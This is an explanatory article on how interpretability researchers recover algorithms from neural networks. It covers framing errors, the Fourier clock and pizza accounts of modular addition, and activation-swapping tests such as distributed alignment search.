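# Inspecting Weights or Testing Hypotheses: How Researchers Find the Algorithms Inside Neural Networks

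## What does it mean to find a network's algorithm, and how can the question be framed wrongly?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. Engineers write a training procedure that adjusts the network bit by bit until it performs a task well, but they do not write the method that the finished network uses, and usually nobody knows what that method is.

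### The parts of a network

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. Its *weights* are numbers learned during training that then stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes for a particular input. A *neuron* multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, often one that turns negative sums into zero. *Hidden neurons* lie between the input and the output, so users don't see their activations.

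Most language models today are transformers, which treat text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). The network first looks up an *embedding* for each token, a list of numbers that represents it. Every layer then adds to the numbers in the list at each position. An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give the others and copies over a mixture of their contents in those proportions. Blocks of hidden neurons work on one position at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that attention heads usually route and combine information, while the neuron blocks transform it and often retrieve stored facts.

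A *circuit* is the subset of these components and connections that researchers believe is responsible for one behaviour. They can test such a claim by *ablation*, which means removing or overwriting part of the network, for instance by setting its activations to zero, and checking whether the behaviour gets worse. If it doesn't, the part may still have contributed, because later components can partly make up for a missing attention head, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

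### Right answers do not reveal the method

Testing a network on many inputs shows what it gets right but not how, because two models with identical outputs may run very different computations, one robust and the other a shortcut. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) mentions image models that identify fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. This shortcut scores well when the test photos also show fishermen holding their fish.

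Small networks with perfect scores also differ inside. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units found to carry this odd-or-even variable in more than 90% of tests had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The networks may still share an algorithm but spread it over different numbers of units, and the set sizes depend on the chosen threshold. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives stronger evidence that algorithms can differ. Networks trained on the same addition task learned qualitatively different algorithms after small changes to the settings or the starting weights.

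### What counts as finding the algorithm

A full explanation has to say what the algorithm is and where in the network it runs, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, put it. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, work through a small case. Take an algorithm with four inputs, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match, checks whether the last two match, and then checks whether those two verdicts agree. Now take a network whose first hidden layer contains these two neurons:

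H1 = max(0, x1 − x2)
H2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

If x1 and x2 match, both neurons output 0. If they differ, only one neuron outputs 1. So the pair of neurons encodes the variable "the first two match", which is true exactly when the two neurons' activations are equal. Neither neuron encodes it alone, because H1, for example, is also 0 when x1 is 0 and x2 is 1.

Finding values that line up is not yet enough for Geiger and colleagues. They also require the two systems to respond alike to interference. Suppose a researcher forces some activations to new values and lets the network finish. Translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same state as making the corresponding change in the algorithm and running that:

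τ(Run(network with change i)) = Run(algorithm with change ω(i))

Here τ translates states and ω translates changes. The equation has to hold for every change in an agreed set, so it covers what would happen under those changes as well as what normally happens.

### Starting from the network, starting from an algorithm

In *inspection-first* work, the researcher looks for structure in the network's weights and activations before naming any algorithm. Sharkey and colleagues describe a cycle of breaking the network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing those descriptions. This approach is attractive because it can reveal an algorithm nobody had thought of. But researchers still bring expectations to what they look at. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of BERT, an early language model, in which people assigned very different meanings to the same directions in its activations,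 depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

In *hypothesis-first* work, the researcher writes down a candidate algorithm as a short procedure with named intermediate variables. They then test whether the network's internal states behave as the procedure predicts, usually by swapping in activations from a run on another input. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, observe that people can propose a logic for two-digit addition because they have mastered the task. Nobody can list candidates in this way for a network that predicts how proteins fold. Méloux and colleagues add that there is no systematic method yet for choosing which of the vast number of possible algorithms to test.

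Whether researchers inspect weights or test hypotheses, in ordinary networks they have no known algorithm to check their findings against. They therefore also test their methods on *planted models*, networks whose algorithm they know because they put it there. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool of the same name that turns a human-readable program directly into the weights of a transformer.

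Most studies mix the practices. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a typical circuit study starts from a task that a person defined, uses interventions to pick out the relevant parts, and then goes through rounds of guessing and experiment that the published paper rarely shows. Studies differ in whether the structure or the candidate algorithm comes first. The order matters because once researchers write down a candidate, it largely determines what they measure.

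### An invented example: sorting three numbers

A network that sorts short lists of distinct numbers might receive 5, 2, 9 and return 2, 5, 9. A researcher who learned sorting from a textbook expects it to use compare-and-swap steps, repeatedly comparing two neighbours and exchanging them if they are in the wrong order. On this list, that means exchanging 5 and 2 and leaving 9 alone. So the researcher searches the activations for a signal that the first pair is out of order.

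The network instead counts how many elements of the list are smaller than each number, and never swaps elements. The number 5 has one smaller element, 2 has none and 9 has two. These counts are the numbers' places in the output, numbered from zero, so 2 goes to place 0, 5 to place 1 and 9 to place 2.

The example is invented, but *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) contains a sorting program of this type, and Lindner and colleagues compiled a version of it into a working transformer. In that transformer, the first attention layer and a block of neurons do the counting, and a second attention layer moves each number to its place. A network that learns sorting from examples may work differently. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on the task and found two arrangements. In one of them, each attention head handles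 part of the range of numbers.

The imaginary researcher would probably find some early encouragement. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a variable out of activations, could recover "the first pair is out of order" because the count for 5 is larger than the count for 2, even though the network has no swap for this information to trigger. The researcher then overwrites the supposed signal, expecting the pair to stay unswapped, but the output is garbled because 5 and 2 now both have the count 0 and are assigned the same place. The test has correctly rejected the hypothesis, but it shows only that this candidate, in this location, is wrong. The researcher would naturally try one of the many other layers or swapping schemes, and nothing in the result would lead them to consider counting.

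Someone who looked at the activations first might have noticed the 1, 0, 2, but in a real network those values could lie among hundreds of others or be spread over many neurons. The observer could also misread them, because on this list the same three numbers also show which input position supplies each place in the output. The list 5, 9, 2 distinguishes the two readings, since its counts are 1, 2, 0 and its source positions are 2, 0, 1. To show that the network uses the counts, the observer still needs to intervene. If the network uses them, exchanging the counts of 5 and 2 in the original list should make it return 5, 2, 9.

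### Framing errors

The imaginary researcher made a *framing error*, which means that the true explanation, counting, was not among the candidates being considered. Running more swap tests would not have added it. If the researcher had proposed counting but placed the counts in the wrong layer, that would have been a mistake of detail, and better measurements would have corrected it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar distinction in statistical terms. (The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) It treats an interpretability method as a way of choosing the best explanation from a set of admissible ones. This can go wrong through *estimation error*, where noise or too little data leads to a bad choice from the set, or through *misspecification*, where even the best explanation in the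 set fits the network poorly. The paper recommends that researchers report how much error remains under the best explanation and treat a short list of candidates as an assumption.

That helps when the wrong candidates fit badly, but sometimes they fit well. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates. When they instead started with candidate algorithms and looked for each one in the network, they tested only two and found perfect matches for both. This is a toy network, and the number of explanations fell when the researchers trained networks on several tasks at once. Still, a perfect score does not guarantee that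 the right explanation was among the candidates.

Framing errors come in at least five kinds, which can overlap.

A hypothesis can describe the right general procedure but name the *wrong variables*, intermediate quantities that the network does not compute. For example, a researcher might look for counts of smaller elements in a network that sorts by counting larger elements and filling the list from the end.

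Researchers can look for the *wrong family of algorithm*, as in the compare-and-swap example, where this mistake also led to the wrong variables. Sharkey and colleagues give a real case, modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. People might do it with simple carries, but a small transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect.

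*Wrong basis or unit of analysis.* In the matching network, a researcher who studied H1 alone would correctly find that it detects "x1 is on and x2 is off", but would miss the algorithm's variable, which is represented by the pair. Single neurons in large networks often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now look for *features*, which are directions or units in the activations that respond to one recognisable property. Hu and colleagues advise treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. They think a single neuron can still be the right choice, since some neurons have a recognisable meaning and change the network's behaviour when researchers manipulate them.

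The question can be framed wrongly by assuming that a network uses only one mechanism. Some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues studied ran more than one addition algorithm in parallel. Ablation can mislead researchers in such cases. If two mechanisms can each produce the answer alone, removing either one leaves the output intact, and the researcher may conclude that the removed part did nothing.

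*A researcher can mistake a true partial property for the whole mechanism*, as with the probe that found the order of 5 and 2. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Silencing one brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The results differ because sudden silencing also upsets the regions downstream. Hu and colleagues insist on separating the claim that the region affects singing, which is true, from claims about what it contributes to the song, which remains an open question.

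For each of these errors, we can ask which practice would have exposed it and what drawbacks that practice has. Inspecting weights takes skilled researchers a lot of time, and it can turn up convincing patterns where there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several methods that give plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. Testing a stated hypothesis gives a clearer result, but only for algorithms that someone has thought to propose.

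## How was the Fourier method for modular addition read from a network's weights?

In addition modulo 113, the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on this task and worked out from its weights that it adds numbers using sines and cosines, the Fourier-based method mentioned earlier. Modular addition has since become a standard test case for interpretability, and later researchers have revised their original interpretation.

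### How the researchers noticed the waves

The project began with an unexplained training result at OpenAI. Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports that a team there was training a small transformer to add modulo 97 when a team member went on holiday and forgot to stop the run. The network had memorised its training examples but was failing on all others. Much later, it suddenly began to answer the unseen ones correctly, which the team called *grokking*. When the team plotted the network's internal representations of the numbers in two dimensions, they formed a circle. The OpenAI paper did not explain what calculation the network was doing.

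Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum then looked for the calculation in a simpler network. In their first write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), they credit Lieberum with observing that the activations and weights were strongly periodic, meaning that the values rose and fell at regular intervals as an input number increased. This led them to Fourier transforms, a standard tool for describing periodic patterns.

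Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the model was so tiny he thought he ought to be able to reverse engineer it. He stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood the method, then spent another week or two refining his account. In hindsight it seemed the obvious way for a neural network to add, but he said it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He also knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with the same algorithm independently, though he did not say whether that researcher had started from a network or from the task.

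### From the embedding to the output

The network receives three tokens: a, b and an equals sign. It represents each as a list of 128 numbers, passes them through four attention heads and 512 hidden neurons, and produces 113 scores called *logits*, one for each possible answer c. Its answer is the c with the highest score. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using *weight decay*, which steadily shrinks weights that do little to reduce the training error. The network soon got every training pair right, but it needed about 10,000 passes through the training data to get nearly all the other pairs right.

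The researchers began with the embedding matrix. Each of its 128 rows holds one value for each number from 0 to 112. A discrete Fourier transform rewrites a row as a constant plus a cosine wave and a sine wave at each of 56 frequencies. A wave of frequency k completes k full cycles over the 113 numbers. A row that looks jumbled can turn out to contain very few waves. In a network that adds modulo 7, for example, the row 1, −0.22, −0.90, 0.62, 0.62, −0.90, −0.22 is a single cosine wave of frequency 2.

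Any row can be rewritten as waves without losing anything, so the rewriting alone proves nothing. The evidence is that only six frequencies had any appreciable strength: 14, 31, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and Lieberum would have expected all the frequencies to be about equally strong if waves had no special role in the network. Later parts of the network make significant use of all of these except 31, and the researchers did not know why. The particular frequencies seem arbitrary, since they change when training starts from different random weights. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces the frequencies to those starting weights and compares the process to a lottery.

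Nanda and colleagues then multiplied the network's last two weight matrices together, which gave a single matrix showing how much each of the 512 neurons raises or lowers each of the 113 logits. A matrix of this size can have up to 113 independent directions (its rank), but this one has only about ten, which are a cosine wave and a sine wave over the possible answers c for each of the five key frequencies. A matrix built from those ten waves alone differs from the real one by less than 0.55% of its size, so the output depends almost entirely on ten combinations of the neurons' activations.

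What do those ten combinations contain? For the cosine at frequency 14, the researchers found approximately

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb), where w = 2π × 14/113.

This is very close to a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

The two coefficients are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, as the formula requires, though a Fourier transform does not force them to be. The combination is therefore about 44.1 times cos(w(a+b)). The other nine combinations also matched a cosine or sine of the sum, and in all ten cases the match accounted for 93% to 98% of the variance.

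The output weights apply one more identity:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers for each answer c, the network can store them in its weights, and this step needs only multiplication by constants and addition. Nanda and colleagues called the whole procedure *Fourier multiplication*:

1. Look up the cosine and sine of wa and wb at each key frequency.
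2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of w(a+b).
3. Score every candidate c by cos(w(a+b−c)), add up the scores over the frequencies, and choose the highest.

Geometrically, each number is a rotation around a circle, and the network adds numbers by performing one rotation after the other. It never has to subtract 113, because rotating past a full circle wraps around to the start.

### An example modulo 7

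Take a = 3 and b = 5. Their sum is 8, which is 1 modulo 7. At frequency 1 each step on the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 sits at 154.3 degrees and 5 at 257.1 degrees. The cosines are −0.90 and −0.22, and the sines are 0.43 and −0.97. The identity gives

(−0.90)(−0.22) − (0.43)(−0.97) ≈ 0.62,

which is the cosine of 51.4 degrees, the position of the number 1. The network then compares this rotation with every candidate answer. The table shows the scores, cos(2πk(a+b−c)/7), for frequencies k = 1 and k = 2.

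| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than its neighbours 0 and 2. Frequency 2 places the numbers around the circle in a different order, so the next-highest scores belong to 4 and 5. Only the right answer scores highly on both frequencies, and its margin grows to 1.60. Part of that growth comes from adding two scores, but the average margin per frequency also doubles, to 0.80. Using more than one frequency matters much more modulo 113, where a single frequency separates the right answer from the nearest wrong one by about 0.0015.

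### Testing the reading

If the network works this way, its logits should be a weighted sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) over the five key frequencies. There are 113 × 113 × 113 logits, about 1.4 million, and the formula has only five adjustable numbers. Nanda and colleagues fitted those five numbers and accounted for 95% of the variance in the logits. They also replaced the network's logits with the formula's and measured the *loss*, which is lower when a model gives the right answer more probability. The loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

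The ablations support the same conclusion. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss considerably, and without all the key frequencies the network performed no better than chance. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, but the loss was already minute, so the network only became a little more confident in answers it already had right. When the researchers removed the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a model would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

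These tests were unusual because the researchers removed waves from a table of the network's results on all 12,769 pairs, rather than changing a value while the network worked on a single input. Nanda told AXRP that this was a strange thing to do and "reasonable to take issue with". However, the team also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with formulas in sines and cosines of a single frequency, and the loss rose by only 3%.

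The reading also explained why accuracy on unseen pairs jumped suddenly during training, which it had not been built to explain. Nanda and colleagues went back over the training run and measured how well the network would have done with only the key frequencies. This score began to improve long before the network got unseen pairs right. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the network was building the Fourier method while still relying on memorised answers. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped.

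Step 2 was the least tidy part of the account. It requires multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb). Attention can do this, because the weights it gives to positions themselves depend on the input, but hidden neurons have no direct way to multiply two inputs. Nanda and Lieberum found that the network used both, and the role of the neurons surprised them. They explain it with an approximation:

max(0, 0.5 + cos(kx) + cos(ky)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(kx) + 0.695 cos(ky) + 0.43 cos(kx) cos(ky)

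Applying a ReLU to a sum, which sets negative values to zero, produces a product term. Most of the later debate has been about this step.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong and colleagues gave the name *clock* to the method that Nanda's team had found, and asked whether networks always learn it. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed to give every position the same weight, so that it could no longer multiply. Both types arranged the numbers in circles in their embeddings, so a researcher who had examined only the embeddings would have concluded that the two types worked the same way.

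Zhong and colleagues sorted the scores for the correct answer by a − b, the difference between the inputs. With fixed attention, the score depended strongly on this difference, whereas the clock formula always gives the correct answer the same score. The two inputs also had interchangeable effects on the output with fixed attention, where the measure of symmetry was 99%, compared with 33% for ordinary attention. Multiplication generally breaks this symmetry.

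*The Clock and the Pizza* proposed that the network with fixed attention uses a method it called the *pizza*. The network takes the midpoint between a and b and finds the line through the centre of the circle and that midpoint. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line, so the line identifies the answer. In the modulo 7 example, 3 and 5 are at 154 and 257 degrees. Their midpoint lies in the direction of 206 degrees, and doubling that gives 411, which is the same as 51 degrees, the position of 1. The doubling is necessary because midpoints on the same line can fall on either side of the centre. The network can do this using absolute values, which neurons can compute easily because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x).

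The midpoint is close to the centre when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, and then its direction is hard to read. This is why the pizza score has an extra factor:

Clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

Both 4 + 4 and 3 + 5 equal 1 modulo 7. With frequencies 1 and 2, the clock algorithm scores the answer 1 at 2.00 for both sums. The pizza algorithm scores it at 2.00 for 4 + 4 but only 0.85 for 3 + 5.

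When Zhong and colleagues reduced the fixed-attention network to one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits. The clock formula explained 75%, although they had good evidence that it was the wrong one. A good fit is therefore weak evidence until a rival formula has been tried. They also varied how much of the ordinary attention a network kept. Networks that kept more tended to use the clock, and those that kept less tended to use the pizza. The switch between the two was fairly sharp and came later in wider networks.

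On this account, Nanda and colleagues had read their own network correctly, but it would have been wrong to assume that every transformer with a circular embedding adds in the same way. Zhong and colleagues found the second method mostly by inspection, when the output patterns did not match the known algorithm. But they needed the clock formula to see the mismatch, so they were already using the earlier result as a hypothesis.

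### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more general strategy. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number can be recovered from its remainders. Suppose an unknown number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on. Those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and the only number in the range that meets both is 10.

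This cannot work exactly for 113 or 59, because both are prime and have no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks do something similar with approximate groups. Each wave picks out numbers that are close together on the circle for its frequency, and the network selects the number that all its waves pick out. In the table for modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 2 gives them to 1, 4 and 5. Only 1 is in both groups.

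McCracken and colleagues prove that if a network's frequencies are chosen at random, the number needed for the right answer to win by a clear margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus n (O(log n)). By their formula, a modulus of 113 needs six frequencies for a 90% chance that the right answer beats every rival by at least a tenth of the maximum score, and a modulus ten times larger needs about two more. When they trained clock, pizza and simpler networks on a wide range of moduli, the number of learned frequencies closely followed a logarithmic curve. However, networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use about n/2 frequencies, and the researchers do not know why adding a layer or an embedding reduces the number so much.

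The researchers initially hypothesised that when n does have factors, networks would use the exact theorem. Early results encouraged them because the networks favoured frequencies that divide n. But many networks learned only one such frequency, alongside others that do not divide n. When the researchers inspected the neurons, those with frequencies that divide n behaved no differently from the rest. This showed that the hypothesis was too narrow, so they replaced exact groups with approximate ones.

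How much the general strategy explains is debatable. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search procedure that programmers can implement with different data structures. The comparison is fair, but a description that general omits, by design, how a network gets from two angles to their sum. It also covers almost any network whose neurons respond in waves, which lets the researchers conjecture that it extends to networks trained on permutations. The pizza formula is more useful for predicting which inputs will be difficult for a network.

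Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a more specific claim: networks do not learn the pure clock in practice. They model each neuron in the first hidden layer, before it cuts off negative values, as the sum of one wave in a and one wave in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The shifts φ and ψ set where each wave starts. If φ = ψ in every neuron, the neurons that share a frequency together carry only two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb), which are twice the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons carry both angles separately. Neither case matches the clock, where the neurons would receive the angle of the sum already computed.

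They compared where neurons respond most strongly across 703 trained models. Networks with ordinary attention and with fixed attention were almost indistinguishable, and both mostly had matching shifts. They also downloaded the example networks that Zhong and colleagues published. In the supposed clock network, two quantities accounted for more than 99% of the variance in a group of neurons, and they formed the same filled disc as in the pizza network.

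This is strong evidence about the first hidden layer. It weakens the idea that attention does the multiplication in a clock network, which was central to how Zhong and colleagues distinguished the two methods. It weakens the original reading less, because Nanda and colleagues described neurons after the cut-off, when product terms have appeared, and Nanda and Lieberum had already shown how the cut-off creates them. It also doesn't invalidate the measurements of Zhong and colleagues. Their two example networks differed greatly in how symmetrically they treated the inputs, and networks could share a first-layer shape but process it differently afterwards.

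The disagreement is partly about what "the same algorithm" means. Ziming Liu, one of the researchers who described the pizza method, told Quanta Magazine that both methods use circles but handle the sines and cosines differently, and that his team called them different algorithms for this reason. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues consider the shared geometry more important. Both sides could accept that trained networks represent numbers as waves and favour answers near the right rotation.

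Researchers still treat the Fourier and pizza methods as distinct. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained networks without attention to add modulo 31, using many different training rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the Fourier method, and none produced the pizza method. Their networks receive a and b side by side. This result agrees with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' finding that neurons in networks of this design keep the two angles separate, although the two papers use different labels. The training rule also greatly affected how many neurons took part in the same algorithm. The effective number in the first hidden layer was 154 out of 256 with a standard rule and 254 with a modified one.

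### What made inspection work here

Nanda later called the project an unusually easy case because it involved a small model and a clean mathematical task. The model was small enough for the researchers to examine every matrix. The task has only 12,769 possible inputs, so they could tabulate each neuron's behaviour on every one and take the Fourier transform of the table. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that. Weight decay also helped by removing memorised answers that would have obscured the pattern. Some details still remained unexplained, including the unused sixth frequency and a group of neurons that are always active.

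The most important advantage was that the structure became simple once the researchers described it in waves. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the mathematical reason. Write χₖ(x) for the wave of frequency k at the number x, with its cosine and sine packed into one complex number. Adding c to x then only multiplies the wave by a constant:

χₖ(x + c) = χₖ(c) × χₖ(x)

Addition modulo 113 looks like a table of 12,769 separate facts in the original numbering, but representing the numbers as waves reduces it to a small set of multiplications. Anyone who knew this mathematics could have chosen the Fourier basis before looking at the weights.

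Choosing the Fourier basis amounted to a hypothesis about which terms best describe the network, because the choice determined which patterns would look simple and which would look like noise. Nanda and Lieberum stress that it is just a change of basis, which loses no information and assumes no algorithm. They chose it because they had already seen that the activations were periodic. It was a good hypothesis to start from because its failure would have been visible. If the strength had been spread over all 56 frequencies, they would have known to look elsewhere. It also left the algorithm open, since the clock, the pizza and the approximate remainder theorem all use waves, and the frequencies in the embedding do not distinguish them.

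The choice of basis can hide how other networks work. The debate over clocks and pizzas began with the minority of Zhong and colleagues' networks that had circular embeddings. By their standard, only 34% of the one-layer transformers qualified, and between 6% and 12% of the deeper ones. The others also reached perfect accuracy, but their embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves, and the team left them for future study. Liu said of the clock and the pizza that "it just happens that it finds something we humans can interpret". Some of the remaining networks may still compute with waves, since McCracken and colleagues found single waves in first-layer neurons across many architectures and training settings.

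Later researchers have been able to start from what Nanda's team found. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines an image generator that receives pictures of two numbers and draws their sum. It checks directly for the trigonometric identities, and finds the separate waves in the attention layer and their products in the neurons that follow. It requires both periodicity and the product terms as evidence of the algorithm.

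## How does testing a stated hypothesis by swapping activations work, and what has it corrected?

Researchers who know the Fourier method can look for it in other networks. But a good fit to the outputs does not establish which method a network uses, as the clock and pizza examples showed. A stricter test is the *interchange intervention*, in which researchers replace some of the network's activations with those from a run on another input and check whether the output changes as the stated algorithm predicts.

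### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the procedure with an imaginary network that adds three digits, x, y and z:

1. Write down an algorithm with its intermediate variables. A person might add x and y, then add z to the result. This algorithm has one intermediate variable, S = x + y, and its output is S + z.
2. Choose an *alignment*, which is a claim about which part of the network holds which variable. For example, a group of neurons L might hold S. Nobody knows the right group in advance, so researchers test many.
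3. Run the network on a *source* input and record the activations at L.
4. Run the network on a *base* input, but overwrite L with the recorded activations and let the network finish.
5. Make the matching change in the algorithm: compute S from the source and add the base's z. Compare the two outputs.
6. Repeat this for many pairs of inputs.

Later papers usually summarise the results as *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction.

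Take the base (1, 2, 3), which adds up to 6, and the source (4, 5, 9). If L holds x + y, the swap brings in 4 + 5 = 9, the network adds the base's 3, and the answer is 12. If L holds y + z, the swap brings in 5 + 9 = 14, the network adds the base's 1, and the answer is 15, so a single run is enough to distinguish these two hypotheses.

An answer of 12 would still not prove that L holds x + y. The network would also return 12 if L held z alone, since 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. The choice of source determines which hypotheses a swap can tell apart, as the predicted answers for three different sources show:

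| What L holds | Source (4, 5, 6) | Source (4, 5, 9) | Source (4, 7, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| x | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| y | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| z | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| x + y | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| x + z | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| y + z | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| x + y + z | 15 | 18 | 20 |

Geiger and colleagues illustrated the swap with the source (4, 5, 6). With that source, the answer is 12 whichever pair of numbers the network adds first, so you can't tell from the result which pair it was. The source (4, 7, 9) gives a different answer for each pair.

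They then applied the procedure to real networks that judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their candidate algorithm compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the comparisons step by step. A model based on BERT got 88% of unseen examples right, and a recurrent network got 46%. They took 1,000 examples, swapped activations between every pair, and looked for the largest set in which every swap gave the predicted result. For almost every variable in the algorithm, they found a sizeable set for BERT and a much smaller one for the recurrent network. They only counted sets with at least one swap that should have changed the answer, because a part of the network that does nothing could otherwise pass whenever the algorithm predicted no change.

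The study also found that probes could decode the relation between the two sentences' object phrases from nearly every location the researchers examined, but swapping activations transferred that relation at only a few. The network therefore used the relation in only a few of the places where it was present, which probes alone could not have shown.

### When a variable is spread over many neurons

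Swapping whole neurons can reject a correct algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a tiny example. A network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2
h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The network answers "true" when h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) gives a larger sum, 1.88, so the network is always right.

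Suppose the hypothesis is that h1 holds the first input. Then copying h1 from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) should change the answer to "true". But the source's h1 is 0.60 and the base's h2 is 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the network answers "false".

The algorithm is fine, but the alignment is wrong because the two neurons hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each neuron contains some of both. If the researcher rotates the activations back by 20 degrees, swaps the first coordinate and then reapplies the 20-degree rotation, the network receives exactly what it would have computed for (1, 1) and outputs "true".

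*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such rotations automatically. It starts with an arbitrary rotation of a layer's activations and assigns some of the rotated coordinates to each of the algorithm's variables. It then swaps those coordinates between runs, compares the network's answers with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to reduce the disagreement. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed, but researchers have also used the same comparison to train a network to match an algorithm.

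Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a version of the earlier matching task, in which the network takes two pairs of objects and outputs true if both pairs match or neither does. The candidate algorithm has one variable for each pair. In the first layer of a small network, DAS reached an IIA of 1.00, where chance was about 0.50. The best alignment from a search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60, and the whole-neuron alignment closest to the learned rotation reached 0.73. A researcher who could only swap neurons would probably have concluded that the network did not compute whether each pair matched.

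A perfect score did not settle what the variables were. Another network, based on BERT, judged pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a perfect alignment for a variable recording whether the first word implies the second, as "taxi" implies "car". The researchers then split this variable into two parts, one for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network was storing both words and had not yet computed the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps their relation, so the original test could not distinguish storing the words from storing the relation. When the researchers tried to split the earlier network's matching variable in the same way, the result was at chance level, so that network had computed whether the objects matched.

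DAS also lets researchers run the three-number sum on a real model. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They tested every row of the table except "nothing relevant". Up to layer 4, the model held the three numbers separately. By layer 11, it held only the total. In between, x + y scored higher than the other two pairs, probably because the model processes the numbers from left to right and has access to x but not z when it reaches y.

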